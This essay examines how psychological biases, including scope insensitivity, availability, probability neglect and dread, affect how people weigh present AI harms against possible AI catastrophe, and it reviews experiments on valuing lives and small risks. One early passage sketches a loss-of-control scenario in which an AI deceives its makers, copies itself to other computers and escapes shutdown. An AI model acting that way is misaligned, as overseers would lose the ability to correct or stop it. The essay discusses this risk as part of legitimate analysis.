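# How risk-perception biases affect the weighing of present AI harms against AI catastrophe

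## Present harms, possible catastrophe and four tendencies of judgement

Risk perception is people's judgement of how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do. Its study grew out of the early nuclear age, when experts and the public disagreed about how dangerous various technologies were. People now disagree about which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to address first, and there are specialists on both sides. Some think governments and researchers should start with the damage AI systems already do, while others think they should start by preventing a catastrophe that has never happened and may never happen. The evidence for present harms comes from court files and complaint counts, and the evidence for catastrophe comes from arguments and forecasts, so the two are hard to compare directly. People therefore have to rely on judgement, and psychologists know a fair amount about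 how such judgements can go wrong.

### Two kinds of concern

Present harms are damage that AI systems in use already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation and job loss. One example is the wrongful arrest in Kentucky of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after facial recognition software identified him as the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, and a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years.

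Fraud reaches far more people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Some criminals cloned the voice of a victim's relative and faked an emergency over the phone. Most of the money, $632 million, was lost to investment schemes, in which criminals used AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements.

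Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. One route is weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system whose goals conflict with its makers' deceives them, copies itself to other computers and gains so much power that nobody can switch it off. Neither catastrophe has happened, so the odds people give for them are opinions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts how, in September 2026, millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers discuss a 10% or 20% chance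 of catastrophe, and sometimes far more.

Many writers call concern about present AI harms "near-term" and concern about catastrophe "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to both labels. They point out that discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future and that difficulty controlling AI may cause serious harm within a decade. The two concerns differ in whether the harm has already occurred.

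Research on present harms is mostly called AI ethics, and research on catastrophic risk is mostly called AI safety. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics gained momentum when systems in use began to do visible, documented damage, whereas AI safety grew out of arguments that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made about extinction. These different origins still show in the fields' vocabulary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found injustice, facial recognition and lack of recourse only on the ethics side, and catastrophic risk only on the safety side. However, the border depends partly on how the fields are defined. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for instance, counts social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier safety.

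Present-harm advocates hold that harms already occurring should come first in AI policy and attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* takes this view. It calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and argues that the foremost concern should be suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies are known to make possible. Catastrophe-focused advocates hold that preventing an AI catastrophe should come first, or deserves far more effort than it gets. According to Bristow and colleagues, they usually argue that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably while no method exists to guarantee that an AI system's goals fit with human ones. Bristow and colleagues think the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is one of the root disagreements between the camps. Two people who share the same values and reason equally well can therefore still disagree about what should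 come first because they estimate that likelihood differently.

Many people hold both concerns. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classed 51% of 4,564 researchers with at least two relevant conference papers as having a mixed record. That figure probably overstates the overlap, since the classification relies on keywords and one stray term could make a record mixed. Open hostility is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 papers as radical confrontation with the other field, and about 95% did not engage with the dispute at all.

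Priorities matter because money, talent and attention are limited. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", according to which work against unlikely but enormous dangers draws resources away from people AI is hurting now. Official reviews also involve choices about which risks to cover. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their review to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

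### Expected loss as a yardstick

To say that people give a danger too much or too little weight, one needs a standard to compare them with. The usual one is expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

If one hazard is certain to kill 1,000 people and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50 million, their expected losses are 1,000 and 5,000 deaths. The second is five times worse by this measure, although it will almost certainly never happen. If its chance is instead 1 in 100,000, its expected loss falls to 500 deaths and the first hazard becomes the worse one. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to tell whether the chance of one is 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

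Risk managers nevertheless weight a risk's impact by its likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the international standard ISO 31000, which recommends ranking risks this way and then allocating effort in proportion.

Some people reject ranking harms by expected loss because their moral values are egalitarian or prioritarian. Bristow and colleagues explain that these values direct attention to those who bear the heaviest burdens. Someone who puts wrongful arrests ahead of a larger expected loss because of these values has not miscalculated or shown a bias.

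### Shortcuts, biases and the four tendencies

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that often works. For example, a traveller who knows nothing about two restaurants will usually eat well by picking the crowded one over the empty one. A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, meaning the errors lean in one direction and do not cancel out. The same shortcut can produce good guesses in one setting and a bias in another. Restaurants near a station, for instance, may be crowded only because of their location.

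Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, adopt a definition of cognitive bias as a systematic distortion relative to some aspect of objective reality. Police figures can provide that reference point for burglary, but nothing can do so for human extinction by AI, at least not in time to be useful, which makes it hard to prove that someone's estimate of that risk is biased. Davies and Roy-Stang also note that researchers have identified more than 200 behavioural biases, some under several names, and that there is no proper scientific classification of them. The four tendencies below overlap, but the formula for expected loss helps to distinguish them.

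Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern to grow far more slowly than the number of people or things at stake. Someone who gives $20 when a flood hits one village may give $25 when a flood hits fifty.

People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a break-in next door, a householder may think burglary has become far more common. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* that the heuristic can also make people complacent. Those who remember hurricane warnings that came to nothing may stay at home when a hurricane does strike.

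Probability neglect is different because a person may know the probability but give it little weight, reacting instead to how bad the outcome would be. A parent who has read about a shark attack may keep the children out of the water whether the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred million. Sunstein connects the tendency with strong emotion, which focuses people on the outcome rather than the odds.

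Dread is the group of qualities (uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic, involuntary) that makes a hazard feel worse than its death toll alone would. A passenger may drive calmly to the airport but feel afraid at take-off, because she controls the car but not the aircraft, and a plane crash might kill everyone on board rather than two or three people.

Several of these involve the affect heuristic, which means judging a risk by the good or bad feeling it evokes. A man who loves an open fire may think wood smoke harmless but complain about the same soot from a lorry, without ever having assessed the risk. Davies and Roy-Stang apply the idea to AI and suggest that the same bad outcome will seem riskier when it comes from a system that people already dislike.

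### Why the same tendency can favour either concern

A closer look at the examples casts doubt on the common assumption that people naturally give more weight to present harms because these are vivid and a future catastrophe is abstract. The assumption may still be true, but it needs testing.

Availability is the clearest case. Davies and Roy-Stang observe that a recent film about killer robots could make AI seem more dangerous, and that people may underestimate the danger of extinction because nobody can remember one. Both effects come from judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, and which effect is stronger depends on whether fiction and headlines supply examples as readily as memory does. AI risk was in the headlines in September 2026. The resignation post that set off the alarm, by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

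Present harms can be dull or invisible. Investment fraud with a reported AI element cost victims $632 million in 2025, but all investment fraud cost them more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. People cannot recall an AI harm that they never recognised as one. More memorable crimes may also cause smaller losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" calls in which criminals imitate a loved one's voice, less than 1% of the losses from AI-related investment fraud.

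Scope insensitivity is just as hard to assign to a side. It should weaken people's sense of the difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everybody, which works against catastrophe-focused advocates. It should do the same for the difference between one fraud victim and 22,364, which works against anybody who argues from statistics about present harm. It may favor the case of a single man in a cell, because he has a name and a face, unlike a count of complaints.

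Dread and probability neglect can add to the weight people give both AI catastrophe and present harms. Extinction is fatal, involuntary and beyond anyone's control almost by definition, and a frightened reader may respond to a 1% chance of it much as to a 20% chance. But being jailed because of an AI system's output is also involuntary and outside the person's control, and a parent who hears a child's cloned voice on the telephone is unlikely to think first of how rare such calls are. Someone who regards a catastrophe as science fiction may feel nothing about it, and so have no fear to distract them from its probability.

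### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, some of which provide stronger evidence than others. In a laboratory experiment, they randomly assign people to versions of a task that differ in one way, such as the number of victims in a story, and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the results good evidence of cause. But the stakes are usually small or imaginary, and the experimenter can give participants exact probabilities, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

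In rating studies, participants score many real hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as controllability and familiarity, and researchers look for the qualities that correlate with perceived risk. This method shows how people perceive AI compared with other hazards, but it cannot establish whether those qualities cause the perceived risk, because a person who already fears a technology may call it uncontrollable for that reason.

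In a message trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to read about extinction from AI and others to read about discrimination by AI, then measure how worried each group is about both. This is the most direct test of whether one concern displaces the other. However, participants read material only once and are usually followed for a short time, which is quite different from being exposed to months of news.

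Survey answers about AI risk depend heavily on the question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers in 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3% named existential risk. They criticise an earlier survey that asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They are right that such questions can obscure uncertainty. But their own question doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 10% could consistently name misinformation as their greatest worry.

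Expert forecasts put numbers on events that have not occurred. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 specialists over three rounds, in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. They warn that the results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". It also matters what a forecast counts as catastrophic, since in their study a financial loss above $100 billion could qualify, a much lower bar than extinction. A good record on short-range questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, although no forecaster has a record of predicting extinctions.

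The remaining method is the analysis of arguments, in which a critic asks whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether a charge of bias, if true, would weaken that conclusion. A person moved by a film, for example, may still have got the probability right. Experiments cannot answer these questions, but the critic cannot tell from the argument alone how many people reason the way it assumes.

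## Experiments on the size of a harm: scope insensitivity

The best-known experiment on scope insensitivity grew out of the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages for wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such things with contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state how much they would pay to protect something that nobody buys or sells. Exxon hired a research team to examine whether the answers are accurate. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) started from the basic requirement that people should offer more money to save more birds.

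*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a survey about migrating waterfowl that drown in uncovered ponds of waste oil, which they mistake for water. One group of respondents read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, a second group read 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 to cover the ponds with nets. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by 10%, so the amount offered per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

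Exxon stood to gain from a result that discredited the method. Desvousges wrote in a later preface that he had expected the survey to pass and that the answers surprised him. Accounts of Exxon's role differ slightly. His co-author Kevin Boyle recalls that the team chose its questions without guidance from the company, while Desvousges mentions a list of research ideas from Exxon and thanks its staff for "invaluable guidance". The funding matters less because other researchers, asking about other things, found much the same pattern.

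### A picture instead of a quantity

Kahneman and colleagues argue that respondents were expressing how they felt about a mental image. The description calls to mind an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, and how strongly respondents feel about that bird determines how much they say they would pay. The image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so the number hardly affects the answer. Kahneman and colleagues call this valuation by prototype, where a prototype is the typical member of a category, and they also find it in judgements unrelated to money. For instance, people who have held a hand in painfully cold water later judge the episode by a typical moment and largely disregard how long it lasted.

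Kahneman and colleagues argue against two explanations an economist might offer. They find it implausible that respondents had run out of money to give, because the sums are so small. They also doubt that respondents wanted some birds saved and cared less about additional ones. They cite a study in which Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up all of Ontario's polluted lakes than to clean up those in one region, and they doubt that a few clean lakes would really satisfy the public.

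People respond to the size of a number when they can tell whether it is large. Few respondents know whether 20,000 is a lot of birds to lose in oil ponds, but anyone who sees 2,000 and 200,000 side by side will notice the difference. Even then, people tend to add the size of a loss to their feeling about what is lost, when they should multiply the two. Kahneman and Ritov asked respondents to rate the importance of a decline in an animal population, varying both the species and the size of the decline. Both affected the ratings, but a steeper decline raised them by about the same amount for a popular species as for an unpopular one.

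### Lives saved in large and small disasters

How much people value saving a given number of human lives can depend on the size of the group at risk. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to compare government programmes, two of which would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each of these two would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students first compared each with a jobs or transport programme, and they favoured the one for the small camp more strongly. When later asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger and 42% had no preference.

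Few students seem to have preferred the small camp out of fear that scarce water would start a riot in a crowded one or that the disease would spread again, though these would be reasonable concerns. Only one student mentioned riots, and some of the seven who mentioned reinfection thought it a reason to help the larger camp. In a second experiment, with 162 students, a water-purification plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. Students chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time, even after the researchers excluded those who thought it would save more lives in the small ones. The gap was not widest where water was scarcest, as it should have been if students were worried about riots or reinfection.

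In a third experiment, 165 students imagined running a charity and stated how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required a treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement rose from 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year to 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same figure for every disease, with a median of 100 lives. But when the students saw how many lives each treatment would save, most ranked the treatments by that number, so a good part of the effect comes from how the information is presented.

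### A formula for diminishing concern

Perception works in a similar way. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. Psychologists describe such responses with a power function, which for deaths is

v(N) = N^a

where N is the number of deaths and v(N) is how serious they seem. If a equals 1, every death counts the same. If a is below 1, each further death adds less than the one before. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay that first appeared in 2007, presents equal value for every life as one defensible standard. He allows for another, in which very large losses count for more than their share because they threaten the survival of a society, which would put a above 1. People's responses fit neither standard.

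Slovic argues that statistics of mass death arouse too little feeling to make people act, and he calls this psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the term for survivors of Hiroshima who "ceased to feel". Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues prefer "psychophysical numbing" for the effect in their experiments, because losing feeling helps survivors and rescue workers to cope, whereas someone reading casualty figures just judges them less well. The effect is largely absent when there is a single named victim. People leaving one experiment gave far more to a seven-year-old girl called Rokia than to a food crisis described in figures. Sometimes compassion even falls as the number of victims rises, according to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*. N^a cannot reproduce this pattern with any positive a.

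Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite research in which people's judgments of a war's magnitude grew in proportion to its death toll raised to the power 0.32. At that rate, doubling the deaths makes a war seem about 25% worse, and nine times the deaths make it seem about twice as bad. (They give the last figure as three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5.) Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would seem to reduce the harm about 18 times as much as cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000, although both save 1,000 people. The students' preference for the small refugee camps is consistent with this pattern, but the researchers did not fit an exponent to it.

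Payments rise more slowly still. Fitting the formula to results that Kahneman and colleagues collected gives these exponents:

| What respondents would pay for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Reducing deaths from chlorinated water | about 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |
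| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |

The exponent a also depends on wording, so it is not a fixed feature of the human mind. When researchers gave the same war casualties as deaths per day, it rose from 0.32 to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional. An article from the British Academy attributes the curve to experience. Most deadly events kill few people, so people are used to telling small tolls apart and have little practice with large ones. If so, sensitivity should differ between countries with different histories of disaster.

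### The dispute over scope tests

The bird study was influential in Washington. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration decided that surveys of this kind should have to pass a "scope test", which requires answers from separate samples to change with the amount of damage. The economists who design such surveys believed that good ones could pass.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, concedes that researchers can easily produce insensitivity, but blames poor survey design. Respondents may treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, or doubt that the programme would deliver what it promises. They may also reason sensibly about something the researcher has overlooked. For example, if buying a habitat would protect five endangered species, people told about only two may still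 assume they are paying for all five. Critics had said that few tests with separate samples existed, but Carson counted more than 30. He also went back to the graph behind the Ontario lakes result, where the amount people would pay for all the lakes had been described as "only slightly higher" than for one region, and found that it was about 50% higher.

Critics reply that passing the test proves little, because with enough respondents even a tiny increase in payment can be statistically significant. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) looked for studies that would let them judge whether the increase was large enough. They found three, and judged the increase too small in all of them. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who conducted one of those studies, say in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics misread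 it. Carson would object to judging the increase by its size, since he thinks economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, unless strong extra assumptions are made.

The method remains contentious. An OECD overview quotes the economist Jerry Hausman, who called it "hopeless" in 2012, and refers readers to detailed counterarguments. Boyle, who worked on the bird study, is less critical in his foreword to its 2010 edition. He points out that shoppers see the alternatives before they choose, whereas respondents in a scope test have to price the only level of damage they see. Surveys that show respondents several levels tend to find more sensitivity to scope.

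Carson's evidence counts against the claim that people ignore numbers altogether, but much less against the claim that concern grows far more slowly than the number at stake, which is the one that matters for comparing AI risks. Even his corrected figure for the lakes is only a 50% increase when the area expands to a whole province.

### How bad is extinction?

Catastrophe-focused advocates often argue that extinction is uniquely bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether other people agree, surveying 2,507 participants from the British public, the US public and a British university. In the first survey, 78% of US participants called human extinction bad, and on average participants felt strongly that it needs to be prevented.

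The main experiment used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. In the British control group, 83% ranked them in that order. Participants who did so then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Parfit thought the second was greater, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree, and they did. Only 23% of the British control participants who compared the differences judged the second to be greater, meaning that they found extinction uniquely bad.

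Other groups answered altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third version kept the human deaths and asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone. The fourth promised that if humanity survived, even after a catastrophe and a period of recovery, it would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The shares who found extinction uniquely bad were:

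| Version | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Control: people die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future for survivors | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims. When the victims are zebras, or people who are sterilised rather than killed, the end of the species has more influence on the answer. The evidence is weaker for sterilisation than for zebras, since the American sterilisation result did not differ significantly from the control group's. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, compared with 77% in the version with a utopian future. The researchers also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who saw the control version,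 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, although this group had only 28 people.

Two features of the design may have widened the gaps. Because the reminder directed participants' attention, some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The control version left open whether humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. Participants who doubted a recovery was possible had less reason to think that losing the last 20% as well would be far worse.

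### Insensitivity to numbers and views about future people

The control group's answer need not reflect scope insensitivity, though it resembles it. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the larger one kills 1.6 billion more. A person who counts every living human equally, and counts nothing else, should therefore say that the first difference is four times the second. The majority's answer follows from leaving future people out of the sum and involves no arithmetical mistake.

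Some participants who thought the first difference was greater had probably just not thought of future people. The reminder raised the British share by 27 percentage points, which would be hard to explain if everyone had already considered the long term and dismissed it. But half of the participants who read the reminder still thought the first difference was greater, and forgetting future people doesn't explain their answer. They may believe that killing someone wrongs that person, but that never being born wrongs nobody. In the first survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

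That is a disagreement about ethics, which experiments about birds or refugee camps cannot settle. Schubert and colleagues suspect that careful thought leads people to see extinction as uniquely bad, because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see it that way. The correlation is suggestive, but reflective people can be wrong about ethics.

### What the curve does to concern about AI

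Leaving future people aside, the power function gives a rough idea of how much scope insensitivity could reduce concern about an AI catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would kill 8,000 times as many as one that killed a million. It would seem about 18 times as bad with the exponent from the war study, and only 1.2 times as bad with the exponent from the bird study. These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured the exponent for eight billion deaths. They show how someone could sincerely regard extinction as the worst possible outcome and still feel little of the difference in scale. This matters a great deal once that person multiplies the size of the loss by a small probability.

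The same curve weakens concern about present harms that are small for each person but affect many people. Suppose one faulty algorithm overcharges 10 million customers by $20 each, and another wrongly denies 1,000 families $10,000 each in benefits. The overcharging costs $200 million in total, 20 times as much as the lost benefits. But if concern equals a typical victim's loss multiplied by the number of victims raised to the power 0.32, the lost benefits arouse about 26 times as much concern as the overcharging. The prioritarian values described earlier may explain part of that ordering. Valuation by prototype would produce the same ordering even in people who don't hold those values, because the typical overcharged customer is only mildly annoyed.

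Scope insensitivity may well lead people to underweight diffuse present harms more than catastrophe. A single death in an extinction is terrible to picture, even for someone who ignores the other eight billion. When a small error is repeated across millions of accounts, no single instance is terrible to picture, so the case for caring about it rests almost entirely on the number of accounts affected.

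### From payments and ratings to priorities

These experiments don't directly measure what people want governments to do first. The payments are hypothetical, and people promise more than they give. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which stated amounts exceeded real cash payments by a median of 35%. Rating scales have a ceiling, so a respondent who gives a million deaths the top score can't give eight billion a higher one.

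Answers also depend on what people are comparing. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, respondents would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone, but allocated it only 29 cents when dividing a sum among environmental programmes in general. In another, visitors to a San Francisco museum rated the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a cancer that was becoming more common among the elderly. Some visitors saw the reefs first and others the cancer, and in these first ratings the reefs scored higher. Once visitors had both problems in mind, they rated the cancer much higher.

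In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether making people more sensitive to scale would change their priorities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. All the participants then said how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare and education, and the two groups' answers barely differed. A separate group who spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected losses did not change their priorities either.

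The wording of the question made a larger difference than either lesson. When Coleman and colleagues asked only about extinction, 63% of participants agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another sample, asked to rank eight issues, put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Some people may think that relieving suffering now matters more than protecting humanity's future, but the researchers say they did not examine this preference rigorously. If people are asked only about extinction from AI or only about AI discrimination, a high rating is therefore poor evidence of which they would fund first.

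## Experiments on small chances: probability neglect and overweighting

Expected loss is the number of people harmed multiplied by the probability of that harm. News stories about AI catastrophe often give both, for example a 10% chance of human extinction. Experiments involving money, electric shocks and cancer suggest that people can give such a percentage too much weight, too little or none, depending on how frightened they are and how they learned the odds.

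### Paying to avoid an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine that they were about to take part in a study with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Participants stated how much they would pay to get out of it. Others imagined a chance of losing $20 instead. Some participants read that the chance was 1%, others that it was 99%. The median payments were:

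| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The amounts participants would pay to avoid losing cash follow the odds fairly well. They would pay $18 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, which costs $19.80 on average. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance, which is five times the average loss of 20 cents but still a small sum. The amounts they would pay to avoid a shock barely follow the odds, rising by 43% when the shock became 99 times as likely.

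*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that participants in this experiment would also pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a certain shock. If that is what avoiding a shock is worth, they would pay 35% of its value to avoid a 1% chance of one, which is too much, and only 50% to avoid a 99% chance, which is too little. Raising the chance from 99% to 100% almost doubled the payment.

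Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that people choose by the feelings an outcome arouses, and the thought of a shock is unpleasant whatever its probability. The body seems to react similarly. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) mentions a 1975 experiment in which people's heart rates while waiting for a shock did not depend on whether its chance was 50% or 100%.

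Sunstein (2002) drew on results like these in *Probability Neglect*, which named the phenomenon and used it to explain why the public demands strict regulation of some tiny risks. He claims that probability affects frightened people much less than the standard theory predicts, not that they are indifferent to it. He also admits that it is often hard to tell probability neglect from the availability heuristic. For instance, people are willing to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which would include terrorism. The word "terrorism" may make an attack seem likelier, or it may frighten people so much that likelihood no longer matters to them.

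### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein then ran his own experiment, based on a decision that faced the US Environmental Protection Agency. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. For some the risk was 1 in 1,000,000, and for others it was 1 in 100,000. Half the groups read only that the arsenic could cause cancer. The other half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard in 2008. The mean payments were:

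| University and risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |
| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

Removing a risk ten times as large should be worth roughly ten times as much. In Chicago, the payment rose by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted a smaller rise with the vivid description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The difference was much clearer at Harvard, where the payment quadrupled with the plain description and rose by only 18% with the vivid one.

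It is reasonable to pay more to avoid a painful cancer than an ordinary one, but the worse outcome should raise the payment by about the same proportion at both levels of risk. At Harvard, the vivid description multiplied the payment by 3.6 for the smaller risk but raised it by only 4% for the larger one, a difference that the severity of the disease cannot explain.

Even the students who read the plain description would pay far less than ten times as much when the risk was ten times higher. In Chicago, their payments worked out to $71 million per cancer prevented when the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and $19 million when it was 1 in 100,000. Zeckhauser and Sunstein wonder whether the word "cancer" alone is frightening enough to cause this. Or people may have no feel for such odds. Sunstein cites research in which people offered the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000,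 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each participant saw only one of these risks, and all three sound small.

### How well the results hold

The Harvard groups had between 13 and 20 students each, and every student chose from seven fixed amounts ranging from $0 to "$800 or more". In groups this small, a few students choosing the highest amount can change the mean considerably. The result agrees with the Chicago result, but these two studies alone cannot establish how large the effect is.

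The 2001 paper has fared worse, because another of its experiments failed to replicate. In that experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they chose. This fitted the theory that a prize with emotional appeal keeps its attraction when it becomes unlikely. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 published findings with large samples, put the same choice to 7,218 people. They found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the paper. The failure weakens the case for the general theory, but the replication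 did not test the shock result, and an imagined kiss may not arouse much emotion.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a variant of the shock experiment. They asked the Harvard students how much money they would demand to accept a shock, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. The median was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock a year later, the median was $100 when it was certain and $50 when it had a 1% chance. The groups contained only 12 to 23 students, so the study could easily have missed a twofold difference, but it is much less likely to have missed anything close to a hundredfold one.

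Pachur and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared each person's emotional choices with the same person's choices about money. Their first study had four steps:

1. Forty students in Basel stated how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss.
2. They chose between pairs of drugs, each with some probability of causing a side effect.
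3. They made the same choices again with each side effect replaced by a loss of the sum they had named for it.
4. They rated how upset each outcome would make them.

The side effects upset the students more than the matching monetary losses did. If people weighed outcomes by probability, they should have chosen the same way in both versions, but the students reversed their choice 46% of the time. A rule of multiplying outcomes by probabilities best described the choices of 60% of students for money, but 30% for side effects. A rule of avoiding the worst outcome, whatever its probability, best described 5% for money and 45% for side effects. A study of hotel amenities found a similar shift for pleasant outcomes.

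In another study, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. They opened the probability boxes 5.5 times per choice when money was at stake and 4.0 times when side effects were, so they looked at the probabilities of side effects less often but did not neglect them entirely. A model in which people distort probabilities without ignoring them also described the choices about side effects roughly as well as the worst-outcome rule did.

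In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues found the same shift among 153 Belgian students. When choosing between drugs, about 61% made choices that fitted a rule that ignores probability, while more than 80% weighed probability when choosing between losses of money. Time pressure did not change how many used each rule, which counts against the idea that emotion causes the shift by using up the mental capacity needed for calculation. The researchers suggest that people may be trying to avoid regret, though they call this speculative.

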